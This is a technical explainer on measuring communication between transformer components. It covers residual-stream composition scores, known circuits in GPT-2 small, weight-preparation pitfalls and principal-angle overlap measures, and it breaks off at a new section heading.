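# Measuring how much two network components communicate through shared subspaces

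## How parts of a transformer pass information to each other

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next token. Each layer contains many small components, and the information one component extracts from the text is useful only if a later component can receive it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, therefore want to know which components communicate and how strongly.

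A transformer's design does not directly show how much two components communicate, because no component has a dedicated connection to any other. They all add vectors to one shared space and take their input from it. Two components can communicate to the extent that one writes along directions the other reads, and several measures try to quantify that overlap. Much of the work on these measures uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers have traced some of its internal mechanisms by hand, so the measures can be checked against those findings. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of simple units called neurons.

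### The residual stream

Each token position has its own running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token) plus a learned vector for the position. Every component then adds its output to the running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that layer $\ell$ receives at position $i$ as

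$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$ added there. This is an identity, with no approximation in it. At the input to layer 5 (layers count from 0) the stream of GPT-2 small is the embedding, the position vector, the outputs of 60 heads and the outputs of five MLP blocks, added up, along with any constant offsets the layers contribute.

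Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a vector that a head writes in layer 1 is still present in layer 9 unless some component in between writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do remove information this way. Distant components can thus communicate without help from the layers between them. The design gives the stream's individual coordinates no special meaning. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves as before, so a measure of overlap has to compare directions rather than individual coordinates.

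The stream also has too few dimensions for unrelated components to all use separate directions. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. Some overlap between any two components is therefore expected, and anisotropy, the tendency of a few directions to dominate in many components, can increase it.

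Before each layer takes its input, a normalisation step centres and rescales the residual stream vector. Most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the scale factor depends on the whole vector and so varies with the input. A very large write by one component therefore shrinks what a layer receives from all the other components.

### How heads and neurons read and write

A neuron is the simplest case because it reads along one direction of the stream and writes along one. Its read vector $r$ and write vector $w$ each have 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The neuron computes the dot product $a = r^\top x$, which measures how much of the stream lies along $r$, passes $a$ through a fixed nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(a)\,w$ back to the stream.

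An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each 768 by 64 in GPT-2 small. The first three turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers. For each position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j \le i$, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights, and $W_O$ expands the average back to 768 numbers for the stream at $i$.

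Queries, keys and values never leave the head, so all that the rest of the model can notice is contained in two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$$

The score before normalisation is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j / 8$, and the head writes $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ at position $i$. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, summarise the QK matrix as governing where information moves from and the OV matrix as governing what information moves. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ change with every input, but $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ stay fixed after training, which makes it possible to study connections without running the model.

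Both products are 768 by 768, but everything passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. Three notions from linear algebra describe what that implies.

A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of a few directions. East and north together span the floor of a room, and an arrow that points partly upwards lies outside that subspace. If one head writes along coordinates 1, 2 and 3 and another reads along 3, 4 and 5, their subspaces share one dimension. Each head in GPT-2 small writes into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The model has 144 heads, but twelve 64-dimensional subspaces would fill the stream if they didn't overlap.

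The *singular value decomposition* breaks any matrix into pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a gain, the factor by which it scales its input. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (3, 0) sends (1, 0) to (0, 3) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0). One piece therefore has the first axis as its input direction, the second axis as its output direction and a gain of 3, while the other has these directions swapped and a gain of 0.5. A head's QK or OV matrix has at most 64 pieces with nonzero gain, and their gains can differ greatly.

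The *Frobenius norm* measures the overall size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the same matrix, it is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.04$. For any matrix, using the gains instead of the entries gives the same result.

Newer models depart from this picture in ways that affect measurement. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share the same key and value matrices, so the heads in a group read nearly the same things through those matrices by construction. More seriously, some designs change the stream itself. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) contrasts plain addition with two alternatives. Attention Residuals mix earlier outputs using weights that depend on the content, and Hyper-Connections carry several parallel streams. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models have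 adopted a simplified form of Hyper-Connections. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. With several streams, two components with perfectly matched write and read matrices can still communicate little if the first writes mostly to one stream and the second reads mostly from another.

### Three routes from one head to another

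Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, so a head can affect another head only if the other is in a later layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such ordered pairs. The earlier head, the writer, can affect the later one, the reader, through the reader's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three routes Q-, K- and V-composition.

The routes through queries and keys fall out of a short calculation that Wang sets out in full. Split the stream at each position into the writer's contribution $p_i$ and everything else, $b_i$, so that $x_i = b_i + p_i$. The contribution is $p_i = W_{OV,w}\,u_i$, where $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the writer's own input. Put this into the reader's score and multiply out:

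$$8 \cdot \text{score}_{ij} = b_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,b_j + b_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,b_j + p_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,p_j$$

When a term contains $p_j$ but not $p_i$, the writer has altered the keys. Because $p_j = W_{OV,w}\,u_j$, the product $W_{QK,r}W_{OV,w}$ controls how strongly. When a term contains $p_i$ but not $p_j$, the writer has altered the queries, and $W_{QK,r}^\top W_{OV,w}$ controls how strongly. Both can happen at once in the same pair of heads. The last term, which contains both $p_i$ and $p_j$, adds no independent route. Wang proves that its normalised strength cannot exceed that of either one-sided route.

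Changes to the reading head's queries or keys alter where it attends, while changes to its values alter only the information it moves, through the product $W_{OV,r}W_{OV,w}$. Two heads linked through values behave like a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of their two patterns. For example, two heads that each attend one token back can together move information from two tokens back.

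Each of the three routes is described by the product of a reader's matrix and a writer's matrix. The same holds for neurons, where the product of a read vector and a write vector is a single number. The composition score is the Frobenius norm of such a product, scaled by the sizes of its two factors. These products describe only direct connections. They miss any influence the writer has through intermediate components, whose outputs may be included in the remainder $b_i$.

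### Two circuits that serve as test cases

Testing a measure of communication requires cases where the answer is already known. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable behaviour, and two circuits recur throughout this literature.

The first is induction, the continuation of a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction circuit raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads that do this together. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" carries a trace of "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the second "cat", finds the key that carries the matching trace, attends to "sat" and copies it. The earlier head's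 output therefore affects the later head through its keys. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on common phrases.

Induction circuits are often larger than this minimal pair. In the two-layer model where Elhage and colleagues first described them, two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The evidence that induction heads matter is strong in small models but weaker in large ones, where Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models on a task of learning token sequences from context.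 Zeroing the output of every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and badly hurt the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

The other test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model, presumably under a stricter criterion than a choice between the two names. The model's circuit for this task has 26 heads in seven classes, three of which form a chain at its core. Head 7.9 means head 9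 of layer 7, which some papers write as L7H9.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | the output |

The duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. Induction heads supply much the same signal by a different mechanism. The inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John". The signal is mostly the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser degree, the name itself. Together with induction, this circuit provides a known example of each route, and *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses these three links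 to study how heads communicate.

The IOI circuit is an imperfect answer key because it is not certain exactly which heads belong to it. When every other head is replaced by its average output, the circuit retains 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit does not account for the whole mechanism. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the classification and replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5. A strongly connected pair outside the 26 heads is therefore not necessarily a false positive.

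### Capacity, traffic and effect

Saying that two attention heads communicate can mean that the weights could carry a signal from one to the other (capacity), that a signal does travel between them on real inputs (traffic), or that the signal changes what the model outputs (effect). Each claim requires different evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as proof of another.

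Capacity is a property of the weights, so it can be measured from the matrix products above without running the model. If the product of reader and writer is zero, no direct linear link exists, whatever the input. A large product does not prove that the two components communicate in practice, because the writer may seldom produce anything along the shared directions, or the reader may attend elsewhere when it does. Wang describes his own weight-based map of GPT-2 and six other models as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic".

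Li and colleagues found that capacity and activity were almost unrelated across pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. They measured each pair's capacity by adding up the Frobenius norms of the three products, and its activity by running the model on 100,000 tokens of varied text and correlating the sizes of the two heads' outputs. The correlation between the two measures was −0.03 across all pairs, but 0.20 within the middle third of the layers and within the last third. Both measures are crude, since the norms are not adjusted for matrix size and the activity measure ignores direction. The result therefore does not show that weights are uninformative, but it does show that we cannot simply assume they indicate activity.

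Correlated activity is weak evidence that two heads communicate, because both may be responding to the same upstream signal. A better test is to record the vector that the writer adds on a particular input and compute how much of it the reader picks up. Even then, some overlap shows little, because most earlier heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of any given later head, as Franco and Crovella (2024) observe in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They therefore look for the few directions that account for most of the reader's attention score on a given pair of tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this approach.

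A strong signal may still have no effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a piece of a query matrix that responds strongly to copula verbs, such as "is" and "are", but has no causal importance on some of those tokens. A query affects attention only if a key at an earlier position matches it.

Showing that one component affects another requires intervening on the model. Wang and colleagues worked out much of the IOI circuit with path patching, which changes one connection and leaves the others intact. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced the inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries with the output those heads had produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the model's output favored the right name less strongly.

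Interventions can also mislead, mostly by understating a component's role. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the model's preference for "Mary" dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads that normally do little of this work took over. A small drop after removing a component may therefore mean either that the component did little or that other components compensated for its loss.

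## Choosing and preparing the matrices to compare

Every measure of overlap compares two matrices, one describing what the writer adds to the residual stream and one describing what the reader takes from it. A mistake in choosing or preparing these matrices usually produces a plausible score rather than an error message.

### Which pairs can communicate

A head can feed other heads only in later layers, but whether it can feed neurons in its own layer depends on the model's design. In GPT-2, a layer's heads write to the stream before its MLP block reads from it, so the heads can feed that block's neurons. In Pythia, a family of open language models, a layer's heads and MLP block work in parallel on the same input, so the heads cannot feed that block's neurons. Wang applies a separate rule to each design. Using GPT-2's rule on Pythia-160M, which has as many layers, heads and neurons as GPT-2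 small, would add 442,368 head-to-neuron pairs that cannot communicate.

Some comparisons measure similarity rather than communication, so the order of the components does not matter. For example, Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the query matrices of two heads to see whether heads with similar functions read similar directions. They include pairs within a layer, which gives 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small instead of 9,504. A high score suggests that two heads do similar work, not that one feeds the other.

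### The full QK matrix or the key matrix alone

When a writer affects a reader through the reader's keys, the reading matrix can be either the key matrix $W_K$ or the full product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$. With $W_K$, the score reflects whether the writer's output reaches those keys. The full product also accounts for whether a query can match that output, which is necessary for the output to change an attention score.

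Wang uses the full QK matrix rather than the key matrix alone because a key direction that no query matches has no effect on attention and so should not count. For example, suppose the stream has only two dimensions. The reader's key matrix passes both axes on equally, but its query matrix multiplies the first axis by 1 and the second by 0.1. A writer that writes only along the second axis gets a composition score of 0.71 with the key matrix alone and 0.10 with the full QK matrix. If the query matrix multiplied the second axis by 0 instead, the full-matrix score would be zero, but the key-only score would still be 0.71.

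The full matrix also has a weakness, which is that it weights each key direction by how strongly $W_Q$ amplifies the matching query direction, whether or not such queries occur in real text. The available evidence slightly favours single matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed composition scores from the full products and from single matrices, using $W_O$ alone for the writer in the single-matrix version. They ranked head pairs by score and checked whether heads with known roles, mostly from the IOI circuit, appeared near the top. On a scale where 1 is perfect, single matrices averaged 0.303 in GPT-2 small, against 0.265 for the full products. Single matrices also did better on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two other small models. But this is a loose test, because a score can do well by finding heads with known roles even if the pairs it ranks highly are not connected.

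As long as $W_Q$ has full rank, meaning that none of its 64 gains is zero, $W_{QK}$ and $W_K$ read from the same subspace on the key side. The choice between them therefore matters only for measures that take gain into account.

The same reasoning applies to the other two routes. For queries, the choice is between $W_{QK}^\top$ and $W_Q$, and for values it is between $W_{OV}$ and $W_V$. The transpose on the query route is easy to forget.

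### Folding in layer normalisation

Heads and neurons read a normalised version of the stream vector $x$, so their raw weights do not show exactly which directions of the stream they read. For a stream with $d$ dimensions, layer normalisation computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)x + \beta$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so the expression in large brackets subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. The learned vector $\gamma$ then scales each coordinate separately, and the learned vector $\beta$ adds a constant. The standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, written $\sigma(x)$, is the only one of these quantities that depends on the input.

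Wang moves the fixed parts into the weights by replacing each reading matrix $W$ with

$$\widetilde{W} = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W$$

The component then reads $W^\top\text{LN}(x) = \widetilde{W}^\top x/\sigma(x) + W^\top\beta$, where the last term is constant. If $\gamma$ is 10 for one coordinate and 1 for the others, the reader is ten times as sensitive to that coordinate as its raw weights show, and the folded weights include this factor. The replacement applies to $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and the read vectors of neurons. It also changes a writing head's $W_{OV}$, because $W_{OV}$ contains that head's own value matrix.

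The writing matrices need a matching adjustment. If a component adds the same number to all 768 coordinates, every reader subtracts it, so this part of the write carries no information. Wang removes it by centring each writing matrix, which means multiplying it on the left by the same averaging-out matrix. Centring leaves the product of the reader and writer matrices unchanged, but the composition score also divides by the writer's norm, which centring reduces. Wang's statement that centring leaves every coupling unchanged is therefore true only of the product. If a tenth of a writer's squared norm lay in the uniform direction, centring would raise its scores by about 5 percent.

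Folding cannot remove $1/\sigma(x)$, a single scale factor for each token position. At any one position it scales all writers equally, so it does not change which of them has the strongest connection to a given reader. But it makes the strength of each connection vary with the input, and this uncertainty multiplies along a chain of several components.

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting the average. In these models a uniform write reaches the readers and centring would delete real signal, so only $\text{diag}(\gamma)$ should go into the reading weights.

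Published scores are often not comparable because researchers prepare the weights differently. Yamagiwa and colleagues use unprocessed weights for their main results, while Wang uses folded and centred ones, and this choice can change composition scores substantially.

### Storage conventions and biases

Some papers and software libraries treat a stream vector as a column and others treat it as a row, which determines the order of multiplication and which matrices need transposing. TransformerLens, a widely used library for inspecting language models, uses rows. Merullo and colleagues note that the matrix they call OV is therefore VO in their code.

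Transposing $W_{OV}$ by mistake is hard to notice because the matrix is 768 by 768 either way. The transpose swaps the directions the head reads with those it writes, so the score measures whether the two heads read similar things rather than whether one feeds the other. Wang's code checks for this by comparing its QK and OV matrices with the library's versions whenever it loads a model.

Many models also add learned constants, called biases, to queries and keys. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* shows how to absorb them into the stream vectors, so that the attention score before scaling becomes

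$$(x_i + c_Q)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + c_K)$$

where $c_Q$ and $c_K$ are fixed vectors that produce the same biases when multiplied by the query and key weights.

Scores computed from weights alone usually leave out biases, since no writer can change them. Leaving out the key bias is harmless in GPT-2, because that bias adds the same amount to the score of every token a given query could attend to, so it doesn't affect the attention weights. Leaving out the query bias can matter, because it acts like a query that is present on every input. A writer can attract attention by matching this bias even if the query matrix barely amplifies the corresponding direction, and a score based on $W_{QK}$ does not capture this effect.

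### Rotary position encoding

Instead of adding a position vector to the stream as GPT-2 does, many newer models use rotary position encoding: each head rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position before taking their dot product. The attention score before scaling, leaving biases aside, becomes

$$x_i^\top W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^\top x_j$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The head no longer has one QK matrix but a different one for every distance. Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key composition scores for such models. They suggested using the query and key matrices separately, but did not try it.

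Their suggestion should work because rotating a vector does not change its length, so a composition score based on the key matrix alone is the same at every distance. However, the score does not measure whether any query matches the key. The value route involves no rotation, and Merullo and colleagues found a strong value connection between two heads in Pythia-160M, which uses rotary encoding.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* keeps the full QK matrix and applies the rotation to the token vectors instead. On the key side, it replaces $x_j$ with $M_j x_j$, where

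$$M_j = (W_K^\top)^{+} R_j^\top W_K^\top$$

Here $R_j$ is the rotation for position $j$, and the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which undoes $W_K^\top$ as far as possible. Multiplying $M_j x_j$ by $W_K^\top$ then gives exactly the rotated key. A similar step handles the queries, so each head needs only one QK matrix and one singular value decomposition. The method requires that the query and key matrices have full rank and that each matrix's largest gain is not vastly greater than its smallest. The ratio of largest to smallest gain was below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

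This solves the problem for tracing signals on real inputs, where the positions are known, but it does not give a single score from the weights alone, because the writer's output also passes through $M_j$, which changes with position. Wang leaves the rotation out when scoring the Pythia models. The resulting QK matrix is exact only for a token that attends to itself, where the relative rotation is zero. An induction head may attend hundreds of tokens back, so Wang's query and key scores are less reliable for Pythia than for GPT-2.

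### Heads that share keys and values

Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct also uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share key and value matrices. Each layer has 14 query heads but only two sets of keys and values. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head a copy of its group's shared matrices and treated it like an ordinary head. Any score based on the key matrix alone is therefore identical for all seven heads in a group. These ties made it hard to tell which heads receive the most input, so the researchers left Qwen2 out of that analysis.

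Copies can also make a measure look better than it is. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well several measures identify heads of the same functional class in Qwen2. On query matrices, which heads do not share, three of the measures averaged 0.027, 0.003 and 0.001, where 1 is perfect. On key matrices, the same three all averaged between 0.046 and 0.048, probably because heads in the same group have identical key matrices and all three measures therefore rank those pairs highest.

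With the full QK matrix, the scores are no longer exactly tied, because the query matrices differ, but seven scores that depend on the same key matrix are still not seven independent findings. For analyses of keys alone, counting each shared matrix once is safer, which leaves 48 key matrices to examine in Qwen2 rather than 336.

### Computing the scores efficiently

Each QK and OV matrix is a 768-by-768 product of two factors that are only 64 numbers wide. Wang uses this to compute the composition score for each pair of heads from much smaller matrices, with exactly the same result as multiplying the two full matrices directly.

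The method uses the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix $M$ equals $\text{tr}(M^\top M)$, and moving a factor from the front of a product to the back does not change the trace. For the key route, writing out the factors and regrouping them gives

$$\|W_{QK,r}W_{OV,w}\|_F^2 = \text{tr}(X^\top g_{Q,r}\,X\,g_{V,w}), \qquad X = W_{K,r}^\top W_{O,w}$$

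where $g_Q = W_Q^\top W_Q$, and $g_K$, $g_V$ and $g_O$ are defined in the same way. All the matrices inside the trace are 64 by 64. The other routes use the same formula with different factors from the reader:

| Route | $X$ | Squared norm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | $W_{K,r}^\top W_{O,w}$ | $\text{tr}(X^\top g_{Q,r}\,X\,g_{V,w})$ |
| Queries | $W_{Q,r}^\top W_{O,w}$ | $\text{tr}(X^\top g_{K,r}\,X\,g_{V,w})$ |
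| Values | $W_{V,r}^\top W_{O,w}$ | $\text{tr}(X^\top g_{O,r}\,X\,g_{V,w})$ |

The norms in the denominator simplify too: $\|W_{QK}\|_F^2 = \text{tr}(g_Q g_K)$ and $\|W_{OV}\|_F^2 = \text{tr}(g_O g_V)$.

Computing $X$ is the remaining step that takes the most computation for each pair. In GPT-2 small it takes about 3 million multiplications, while the full product takes about 450 million, or 144 times as many. This factor grows with the square of the ratio between the width of the stream and the width of a head. In Pythia-6.9B, where the stream is 4,096 wide and a head is 128 wide, the factor is 1,024. Wang computed all the head-to-head scores in 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card. The full-size matrices for Pythia-6.9B would have needed 137 GB of memory, over four times what the card has.

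The formula can also include rotary encoding with little extra computation. Replacing $g_Q$ with $R^\top g_Q R$ on the key route, in both the numerator and the denominator, gives the score at the distance that the rotation $R$ represents. Repeating this for several distances shows whether a connection depends on how far apart the tokens are.

### Checking for errors

The most useful general check is to recompute some attention scores and head outputs from the prepared matrices, with the biases and scale factors $1/\sigma(x)$ restored, and compare them with the running model's values. Specific mistakes also have distinctive symptoms.

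| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Including pairs in the wrong order | GPT-2 small has more than 9,504 head pairs per route |
| Omitting the transpose on the query route | Query and key scores are identical for every pair |
| Transposing $W_{OV}$ | Matrix sizes still fit, but recomputed head outputs are wrong |
| Not folding in layer normalisation | Adding a constant to all coordinates of a write changes the product |
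| Centring writes in a model with RMSNorm | Recomputed attention scores differ from the model's |
| Leaving out rotary encoding | Recomputed scores are reliably right only where a token attends to itself |
| Treating shared keys or values as separate | Scores tie exactly within groups of heads |
| Using the wrong factor in the trace formula | The result differs from direct multiplication on a sample pair |

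## Measuring shared directions with principal angles

Principal angles measure how nearly a writer's subspace of the residual stream coincides with a reader's, one pair of directions at a time. Counting the directions they share would be simpler, but two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space almost never share a direction exactly. Even the subspaces of strongly connected heads are slightly tilted relative to each other.

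### Computing the angles

Take two subspaces $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{S}'$, each with $m$ dimensions. Among all unit vectors in $\mathcal{S}$ and all unit vectors in $\mathcal{S}'$, find the two that are closest together. The angle between them is the first principal angle. Then find the next closest pair, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen from the same subspace, and continue until there are $m$ angles. In symbols,

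$$\cos\theta_i = \max\; s^\top s' \quad \text{with } s \perp s_1,\dots,s_{i-1} \text{ and } s' \perp s'_1,\dots,s'_{i-1}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are unit vectors from the two subspaces, and $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the pair that reaches the $i$-th maximum.

No search is necessary in practice. For an output matrix $W_O$ and a query matrix $W_Q$, the procedure is:

1. Compute an orthonormal basis for the columns of each matrix, that is, 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. A QR or singular value decomposition gives one. Call the bases $U$ and $U'$.
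2. Multiply them to get $M = U^\top U'$, a 64-by-64 matrix.
3. Take the singular values of $M$. They are the cosines of the principal angles, from the smallest angle to the largest.

This works because every unit vector in $\mathcal{S}$ has the form $Ug$ for some unit vector $g$ of 64 numbers. The product $s^\top s'$ therefore equals $g^\top M g'$, and its largest value is the largest singular value of $M$. The same argument, restricted to the remaining perpendicular directions, gives the other angles. The singular vectors of $M$ also identify the matching directions, which are useful for later experiments. For example, multiplying $U$ by the first left singular vector gives $s_1$.

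A small example has three dimensions, with axes $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. One plane contains $e_1$ and $e_2$. The other contains $e_1$ and $0.5\,e_2 + 0.866\,e_3$. Both bases are already orthonormal, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share one direction exactly, and their remaining directions are 60 degrees apart.

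Gain doesn't affect the result, because step 1 replaces every direction with one of unit length. The choice of basis for a head's 64 internal dimensions doesn't affect it either. If we multiply $W_O$ on the right by any invertible matrix and adjust $W_V$ to compensate, the head computes exactly what it did before and its output subspace stays the same. A composition score computed from $W_O$ alone can change.

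### Reducing the angles to one number

A pair of heads in GPT-2 small has 64 principal angles on each route, so ranking thousands of pairs requires a summary. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel, the sum of the squared cosines:

$$\text{PK}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{S}') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

The second form is the sum of the squared entries of $M$, so it doesn't require computing singular values. The kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. In the example it is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$ out of a possible 2. For subspaces spanned by coordinate axes, the kernel is the number of axes they share.

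Other summaries are possible, and each discards something different. The chance values below are for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream.

| Summary | Three-dimensional example | Chance value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 0° | about 57° | Everything except the best-matched direction |
| Largest angle | 60° | above 89° | Any overlap short of near-complete agreement |
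| Projection kernel | 1.25 | 5.33 | Whether the overlap is narrow and strong or broad and weak |
| Kernel divided by $m$ | 0.625 | 0.083 | The same, and the number of dimensions involved |

The smallest principal angle is the riskiest one to rely on, because a single direction that everything shares can make unrelated subspaces look connected. For example, Iyer, Siegle and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of inter-areal interactions in mouse visual cortex*, estimated how neurons in one visual area predict activity in another. They made each estimate twice, from separate blocks of recordings, and measured the angles between the two results. Real data should agree across blocks better than shuffled data, but the first (smallest) angle was similar for both, probably because both were aligned to the moment a stimulus appeared. The second angle separated them more clearly.

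The largest angle is close to 90 degrees for nearly every pair of heads, including pairs that share dozens of directions, so it is useful only for checking whether two subspaces are identical.

The projection kernel uses all the angles but does not show how the overlap is distributed among them. A kernel of 10 could mean that two heads share ten directions perfectly and are perpendicular otherwise, or that all 64 angles are about 67 degrees, with no direction shared closely. Only in the first case could the heads pass a signal without weakening it, so the full list of angles is worth checking for any pair that ranks highly. The kernel is also symmetric, so swapping the two subspaces does not change it.

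Dividing by $m$ puts the kernel on a scale from 0 to 1. Some authors also take the square root, which raises the chance value from 0.083 to 0.289. Published overlap values are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

Subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$ have $\min(p, q)$ principal angles. A neuron writes along one direction, so it forms a single principal angle with a head's 64-dimensional reading subspace. The kernel is the fraction of the write vector's squared length that lies inside that subspace, with a chance value of 64/768, or 0.083. For larger subspaces, the score also depends on the divisor. Dividing by the smaller dimension gives a score of 1 whenever one subspace contains the other, so a line inside a plane scores the same as two identical planes. Dividing by the writer's dimension instead gives the share of the writer's directions that the reader can pick up.

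All of these summaries give a direction full weight even if a head hardly uses it. Yamagiwa and colleagues confirmed that every query, key, value and output matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 nonzero gains, but a few gains are close to zero. They also computed an effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those with small gains. It is noticeably below 64 for some heads, particularly in the output matrices. For these heads, the kernel partly measures overlap between directions that the heads hardly use.

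### The level expected by chance

Random subspaces also overlap. To calculate their expected kernel, we can rotate both subspaces together, which doesn't change the angles, so that the first $m$ coordinate axes span the first subspace. The kernel is then the sum of the squares of $m^2$ entries in a random orthonormal basis of the second subspace. Each basis vector has length 1, so its $d$ squared entries add up to 1 and average $1/d$. The expected kernel is therefore $m^2/d$, or 5.33 for $m = 64$ and $d = 768$.

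Yamagiwa and colleagues offer an analogy. If you put a red ball in each of 64 boxes chosen at random from 768, then a blue ball in each of 64 boxes chosen at random from the same 768, an average of 5.33 boxes will contain both colours.

The spread around this average is small. Treating the entries as independent would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,m/d$, or 0.118. They are not quite independent, because the basis vectors must stay perpendicular, and accounting for that gives

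$$\text{Var}(\text{PK}) = \frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)}$$

For GPT-2 small, the standard deviation is 0.108. In a simulation of 100,000 random pairs, this formula fitted the results better than the simpler one.

By this standard, almost all components in a trained model count as connected. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared heads' matrices of the same type, such as queries with queries, the average kernel in GPT-2 small was 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above chance. Random subspaces are a weak baseline because trained components tend to use some of the same directions whether or not they communicate. The formula is more useful for comparing models of different widths than for deciding whether a particular pair is linked.

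It also allows a rough check that the kernel detects something real. There are 16 ways to pair the four matrices of an earlier head with the four of a later one, and Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far each pairing's distribution of kernels departs from the random one. Output matrices paired with later queries, keys or values departed strongly, as expected if the heads communicate. So did matrices of the same type, and queries paired with keys. The pairing of an earlier head's value matrix with a later head's output matrix, which corresponds to no communication route, was the closest to random. Even there the spread did not match the formula, and the researchers advise caution in using the formula for significance tests.

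### Applying the kernel to attention heads

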